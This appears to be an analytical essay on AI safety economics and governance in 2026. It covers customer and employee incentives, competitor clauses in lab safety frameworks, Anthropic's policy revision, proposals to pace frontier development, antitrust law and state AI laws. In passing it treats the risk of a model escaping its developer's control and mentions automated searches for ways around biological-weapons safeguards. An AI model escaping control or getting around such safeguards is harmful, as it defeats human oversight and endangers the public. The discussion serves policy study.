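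Price only partly explains Fable's weak sales. The same Wall Street Journal report says that some users balked at its guardrails, and Kharazian named its data retention rule as another reason. These are the clearest signs in the purchasing data that Anthropic lost customers because of its restraint, and both involve constraints that interfered with customers' own work. None of the commentary on Ramp's or OpenRouter's figures mentions buyers who chose Anthropic because it withheld a model or discarded unsafe training. Some buyers may have done so without telling anyone, but they were too few to stand out.

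Businesses could have rewarded restraint quickly. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that contracts with AI companies are not particularly restrictive and that buyers have more bargaining power than sellers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that among businesses using platforms that offer cheap open models, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI. These buyers divide their work among several models, so they could easily give a careful company a little more of it, but no such shift is visible in the data.

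None of these series isolates the effect of ethics, because OpenAI also showed restraint in 2026. It paused some training in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, the month it drew level with Anthropic on OpenRouter. A better test would have a random sample of businesses make binding choices between offers that vary in price, quality and safeguards. A developer could run a simpler version by giving some customers the option to pay extra for a safeguard that protects only outsiders, with the model otherwise unchanged.

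### What employees give up

Workers may accept less money to work for a responsible employer. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano hired people for short jobs on two online labour marketplaces and told a random group of them about the employer's social responsibility. In both experiments, these workers asked for lower pay than those who were not told. In one of them, the effect was strongest among the best performers.

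Workers were randomly assigned to hear about the employer's good works, so differences between the workers cannot explain the lower pay requests. This is stronger evidence than a survey in which employees say they care about their company's mission. But a short online job is very different from a career at an AI company. Someone who accepts a few dollars less for a day's work may still refuse to give up a very large sum, and a researcher who has spent months inside a company knows far more about its conduct than a worker can learn from an employer's message.

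Data on AI companies suggest that Anthropic is good at keeping its staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI.

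These figures could reflect a preference for a careful employer, which Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits express, or for a fast-growing company whose shares are rising in value. DeepMind kept almost as many of its recruits as Anthropic did after Google had dropped its pledge against weapons work, so that pledge can't explain why people stay at DeepMind. SignalFire's report came out before Meta began its recruiting drive for its superintelligence team that summer, so it is too old to show how the companies compare now.

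At the listing, the average Anthropic employee held shares worth about $44 million, which makes retention even harder to interpret. Some employees will stay until they can sell, whatever they think of the company, and others will be rich enough to leave a job they like. A rise or fall in Anthropic's retention over the next year will therefore be weak evidence about its ethics.

Resignations provide some evidence that employees punish a lack of restraint, though they also show how high employees' standards can be. Coxon left Anthropic in September even though it is widely seen as the more careful company, and he blamed it and OpenAI alike. Freedman's claim that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused some of its training is plausible, but nobody can check it. If it is right, restraint helped OpenAI keep researchers, which matters in a field where a few of them may account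 for much of a company's progress. But the pause would not distinguish OpenAI from a competitor whose researchers had forced it to do the same.

Employees can verify a company's restraint much more easily than customers can, because they see the safety tests, the missed deadlines and the arguments over releases. In this respect, they can reward it more reliably. The company also benefits more if the most talented workers care most about restraint, as in one of Burbano's experiments. Restraint probably helps an AI company recruit, but nobody has separated its effect from those of pay and success.

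### What the share sale can show

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, in the largest share sale on record. Investors bought the shares despite the prospectus's disclosures about safety measures, the pretraining delay and the founders' control. This counts against the strong claim that restraint prevents a company from raising the capital it needs to compete.

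Investment in Anthropic does not show that investors paid extra for restraint. A share price reflects expectations about sales, costs, competition, regulation and the chance of disaster, and restraint may raise some of these and lower others. An investor might dislike all of Anthropic's precautions and still buy shares because its revenue is growing fast.

A comparison with OpenAI at first seems to favour the careful company. Freedom Bunker, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI was struggling at the start of December to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after originally hoping for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. It had also postponed its own share sale to the first half of 2027. One adviser to wealthy clients said none of them had shown interest.

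OpenAI's finances explain most of this without reference to ethics. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI was also asking for a higher price relative to sales. The figures below divide each company's valuation by four times its third-quarter revenue.

| | Valuation | Revenue at the third quarter's annual rate | Valuation divided by revenue |
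|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, share sale | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| OpenAI, price sought | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion | 31 |

If investors had paid a large premium for Anthropic's ethics, one might expect its ratio to be higher than OpenAI's. The comparison is crude, because OpenAI expects its revenue to triple next year and had not found enough buyers at its price. But these numbers can be explained without an ethical premium.

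Share price movements since the offering also do not yet show whether investors reward restraint. Freedom Bunker put Anthropic's value at about $1.4 trillion on December 1, below the offering price, while Fortune reported that by December 4 the shares were about 45% above that price. No news about Anthropic's conduct could justify a change of that size within a few days.

Economists usually isolate the effect of one announcement with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, and then calculate

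abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where α is the share's usual return on a day when the market does not move, and β is how strongly it responds to the market. For Anthropic there is almost no normal behaviour to estimate. When Amodei published his essay on the pretraining delay, the shares had traded for only six days. That morning's rise is also hard to interpret, because index funds were buying and investors already knew about the delay.

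A more informative test would need an announcement that investors did not expect. If Amodei extends the delay in January, and announces it on a day with no other important news, the abnormal return will be a rough estimate of what investors think the extra caution costs. Even then, the share price could fall either because investors dislike caution or because they have learned that the security problems are worse than they thought.

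## Restraint that depends on rivals, and rules that bind them all

Customers and investors have shown little sign of paying for restraint, so a careful company has good reason to limit what it can lose to a careless one. It can reserve the right to relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker, or push for rules that bind every company.

### Clauses that refer to competitors

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, examined these frameworks. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and at least six took competitors' models into account when judging their own.

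They do this by assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a baseline. The baseline can be a world without AI, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. If it is a competitor's model, a careless release by the competitor makes the company's own model look less dangerous, even though that model is unchanged. Few other industries reason this way. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline skip maintenance because another airline had more crashes.

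The table compares four companies' clauses as they stood in October 2025.

| Policy | What lets the company relax | Conditions | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI confirms this rigorously, finds no meaningful rise in overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer | Public acknowledgement, with information to support it |
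| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer has passed, or will soon pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | The added risk is small | Acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security are about as capable | None in the clause | None in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe in question could happen without Meta's model | None in the clause | None in the clause |

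OpenAI's clause has the most demanding requirements for the company that uses it. Google DeepMind's covers only the security of model weights. Meta's applies earlier than the others. A competitor's release can keep a Meta model from being classified as critical, so Meta has no safeguard to relax and no change to announce.

These clauses apply the "someone else will" argument to dangerous users. Removing a safeguard does no harm only if every attacker it stops would get equally good help from a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues doubt that every attacker would. Attackers may not know which model is the most permissive, or may struggle to run it, and they may do more damage with two permissive models than with one.

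The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, it puts its own users at risk, and they are no safer if a competitor's chatbot is just as bad. The risk of losing control of a model also adds up across companies. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

A company also has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own to match would add little risk. If it judges each of these correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all three right about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Even judging its own model is hard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards,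 and applied them as a precaution.

### How small relaxations add up

Even companies that judge all this correctly can lower standards together. Suppose four companies each contribute 1 unit of risk, and each will relax its safeguards if doing so adds no more than 10% to the industry's total risk.

1. Company A is under pressure to launch a product. It relaxes its safeguards and adds 0.40, which brings the total to 4.40.
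2. Company B points to A's weaker safeguards and relaxes its own as far as the 10% test allows. It adds 0.44, and the total is 4.84.
3. Companies C and D reason in the same way, and the total reaches 5.86.
4. A is now the most careful of the four, so it relaxes again. By the end of a second round the total is 8.57, more than twice what it was at the start.

Every step passes the test. After *n* steps,

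total risk = starting risk × 1.1ⁿ.

The total keeps growing because each company measures from where the last one stopped. If all four had to measure from the original 4 units and share a single 10% allowance, A would have used it up and the total would have stayed at 4.40.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor it cites would also limit the damage. B, C and D would each have to stay below A's 1.40, so the total could not reach 5.60, and A would have no laxer competitor to cite in a second round. But one careless company could still lead the other three to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

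Williams and colleagues add a legal reason for companies to hesitate before dropping a precaution. A company that has identified a danger and guarded against it can't easily tell a court that the harm was unforeseeable. Arguing that other companies were equally careless may not help either. In some jurisdictions, if a worker falls ill after breathing asbestos at several mines, each mine can be liable even though the exposure at the others would have been enough to cause the disease.

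### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. Its main promise was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader competitor clause. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the whole policy and dropped the promise to pause.

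The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. The company also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem, but Anthropic (2026) also gave three practical reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Third, it might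 later need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, keeps this structure and contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
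|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as long as it takes to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that case | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

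"Highly capable" here means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

Under the 2025 policy, strict safeguards applied unless a competitor had gone ahead without them. Under the revised policy, the strictest safeguards bind Anthropic only if it is clearly ahead or if all its close competitors can make the same case for safety. None of the commitments requires Anthropic to pause in a close race against even one careless company, which is the situation it says it fears. Anthropic does say in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

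If every company adopted the second commitment, all of them would be strict when each had strong evidence that the others were, but none would have to be strict without that evidence. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both outcomes are also possible under the conditions that make pacing stable.

Anthropic's disclosure rules now require much more than the 2025 clause did. If the company thinks the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

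### What critics made of the revision

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argued that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it would make later agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. In a second post he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

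itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, traces a longer decline. SaferAI, an independent group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, when the company replaced numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. The same article notes that the 2023 policy was never as firm as its admirers thought. It said that the system "implicitly" required a pause, and it reserved Anthropic's right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

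GovAI was more sympathetic. According to itbb, GovAI accepted that the collective action problem was real and pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards. It also warned that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might back away too.

Anthropic has since behaved better than the critics' reading of the text would suggest. It put off pretraining its next model, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October it met one of its non-binding goals almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, and compared the results with those of the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. Evidently, a company can keep a goal it is free to drop. But Mowshowitz's point about trust still stands, because a competitor deciding whether to slow down needs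 to know what Anthropic will do next year, and a record of good choices assures it less than an obligation would.

### Whether a lone pause helps

Defending the revision, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic usually justifies staying at the frontier in the same way, arguing that if the careful company stops, a less careful one takes the lead.

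Recent history gives this argument some support. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writes that tens of thousands of people signed it but no laboratory paused. He thinks none could be confident that the others would follow.

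But the argument supports a much narrower exemption than the clauses provide. It concerns a long halt in development, which could make a company lose its position. Keeping a classifier on a model that is already for sale causes some false refusals and drives away some customers, but a leading company can usually survive that. A short pause also differs from a long one. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training for weeks in the summer of 2026 without any agreement, and both are still at the frontier.

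The case for carrying on is weakest when the careful company is ahead, and Anthropic recognises this in the first commitment of its policy. Mowshowitz cites Peter Wildeford, who argued that if Anthropic does not meet the standards it recommends to the industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed.

### The calls to pace the frontier

If no company can safely slow down alone for long, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools that a slowdown would need. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). The statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow"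 development.

Amodei's essay of September 12 turned the idea into a three-step plan, though the steps did not have to come in strict order. Outside evaluators would get the kind of access to each company that its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

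The other steps depend on the evaluators, whose reports would show whether competitors had slowed down. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

The companies offered to do much less alone than they endorsed. Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported the call for a slowdown, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back a finished model protects the public from misuse, but its developer can still use it to build the next one, so Musk's suggestion would not address Amodei's worry that AI is speeding up its own development.

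A global slowdown would need the help of the US and Chinese governments, and both rejected the proposal at first. Alberto reports that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry, and the United States and China were setting up a hotline for reporting incidents. It also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Neither the accord nor the hotline slows anyone down, though both could make a slowdown easier to organise.

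### How antitrust law treats a joint slowdown

Antitrust law is an obstacle for AI companies that want to slow down together in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A promise by rival laboratories to develop or release fewer models closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

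A court might not accept safety as an excuse even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

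The risk depends on how the companies arrange the slowdown. Felstead goes through several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a safety test triggers a pause.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Drawback for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Competitors may carry on |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate | A court may still see a joint restriction |
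| The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other | High | Fear of a lawsuit may prevent it |

Commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause reliable, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that the companies had an agreement.

Antitrust regulators are suspicious of such arrangements because companies that meet to discuss safety can agree to provide less of it. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than regulations required.

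In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of paying customers across the country. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through Amodei's essay and other executives' replies the same day, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They may struggle to show that public support for a proposal amounts to a contract to carry it out. But successful plaintiffs in such cases collect three times their losses, so even a weak claim gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise executives not to discuss a slowdown publicly. Proven harm of $100 million would cost the defendants $300 million.

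Federal officials have been sceptical of a special antitrust exemption but open to narrower cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". He pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies assured companies they could share technical information about cyberattacks. A similar statement could protect companies that warn each other about a flaw in their models. It might not cover an agreement about when to release models, and private plaintiffs could still sue.

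In testimony described in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, said antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The companies had a strong commercial interest in that discussion, which suggests that their fear is real and not just an excuse to avoid costly safety work.

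A bipartisan bill introduced in July would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks or coordinate delays to address them. They would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay and, if challenged, prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce the risks listed in the bill. These conditions would make it hard to use the law as cover for an ordinary cartel, though the article describing the bill is not a neutral source, because its writers helped develop the proposal.

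Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the slowdown. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and none of them has to trust the others' promises.

### State laws as a common floor

No such requirement exists yet, but three states have imposed duties on every large developer. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the laws in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier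 AI* (2026).

GovAI and Anthropic both say that the companies' own voluntary frameworks helped shape these laws. All the large companies now bear a burden that once fell only on those that chose to adopt such frameworks.

The laws equalise the burden of reporting on safety much more than the burden of the safety measures themselves. A company that publishes a weak framework does the same paperwork as one that publishes a strict framework, and it loses fewer customers to false refusals. None of the duties described here requires a company to delay a release, turn down a military contract or store customers' data for monitoring. A company required to publish a framework can still include a competitor clause in it.

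The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. In the two-firm payoff table, a fine made care the better choice only because it was as large as the profit at stake. Bad publicity may well deter a large developer more than the fine does.

The laws may help most by making companies' conduct visible. When a company has to report an accident within three days, its competitors and customers don't have to wait for it to disclose the accident voluntarily. Illinois's audits could also make it harder to advertise safeguards that don't work, if auditors test the safeguards rather than just check the paperwork. This would narrow the cost gap between careful and careless companies, because a careless company would have to spend money on safeguards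 to earn the same reputation.

### Whether the leaders want rules to burden smaller rivals

A law that requires every company to be cautious can still help some of them more than others. The regulatory capture objection holds that leading firms want regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors can't. Ferguson's "moat-digging" is a version of this objection, and in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf's objection does not depend on bad faith. He asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

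The economics behind the suspicion are sound. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, 2% for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 50% for a start-up with revenue of $20 million. New York's threshold exempts the start-up, which weakens the simplest version of the objection, and Anthropic's policy also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. But a company just above the threshold would still spend about 136 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic would, and it is a more serious competitor than the start-up.

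A law that holds every AI company to the same rate of progress keeps the leader in front for as long as the law lasts. A law that restricts only models beyond the current frontier lets the other companies catch up, so the leader bears most of the burden. A leader that wanted mainly to protect its position would prefer the first design, so if Anthropic or OpenAI argued for the second, that would be good evidence of concern for safety. If either company lobbied to lower the revenue threshold without showing that smaller developers' models were dangerous, that would be evidence against such concern.

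The terms of an antitrust exemption matter for the same reason. Scripps News quotes Amodei asking for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. By contrast, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A company worried mainly about safety should be willing to let officials attend, publish what it agreed, let smaller developers take part and accept an expiry date. A company trying to limit competition would resist most of these conditions.

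Anthropic called for pacing when it was at or near the front, when a slowdown would have helped preserve its position. If it falls well behind and still supports limits that would keep it from racing to catch up, self-interest will be a much less plausible explanation for its support.
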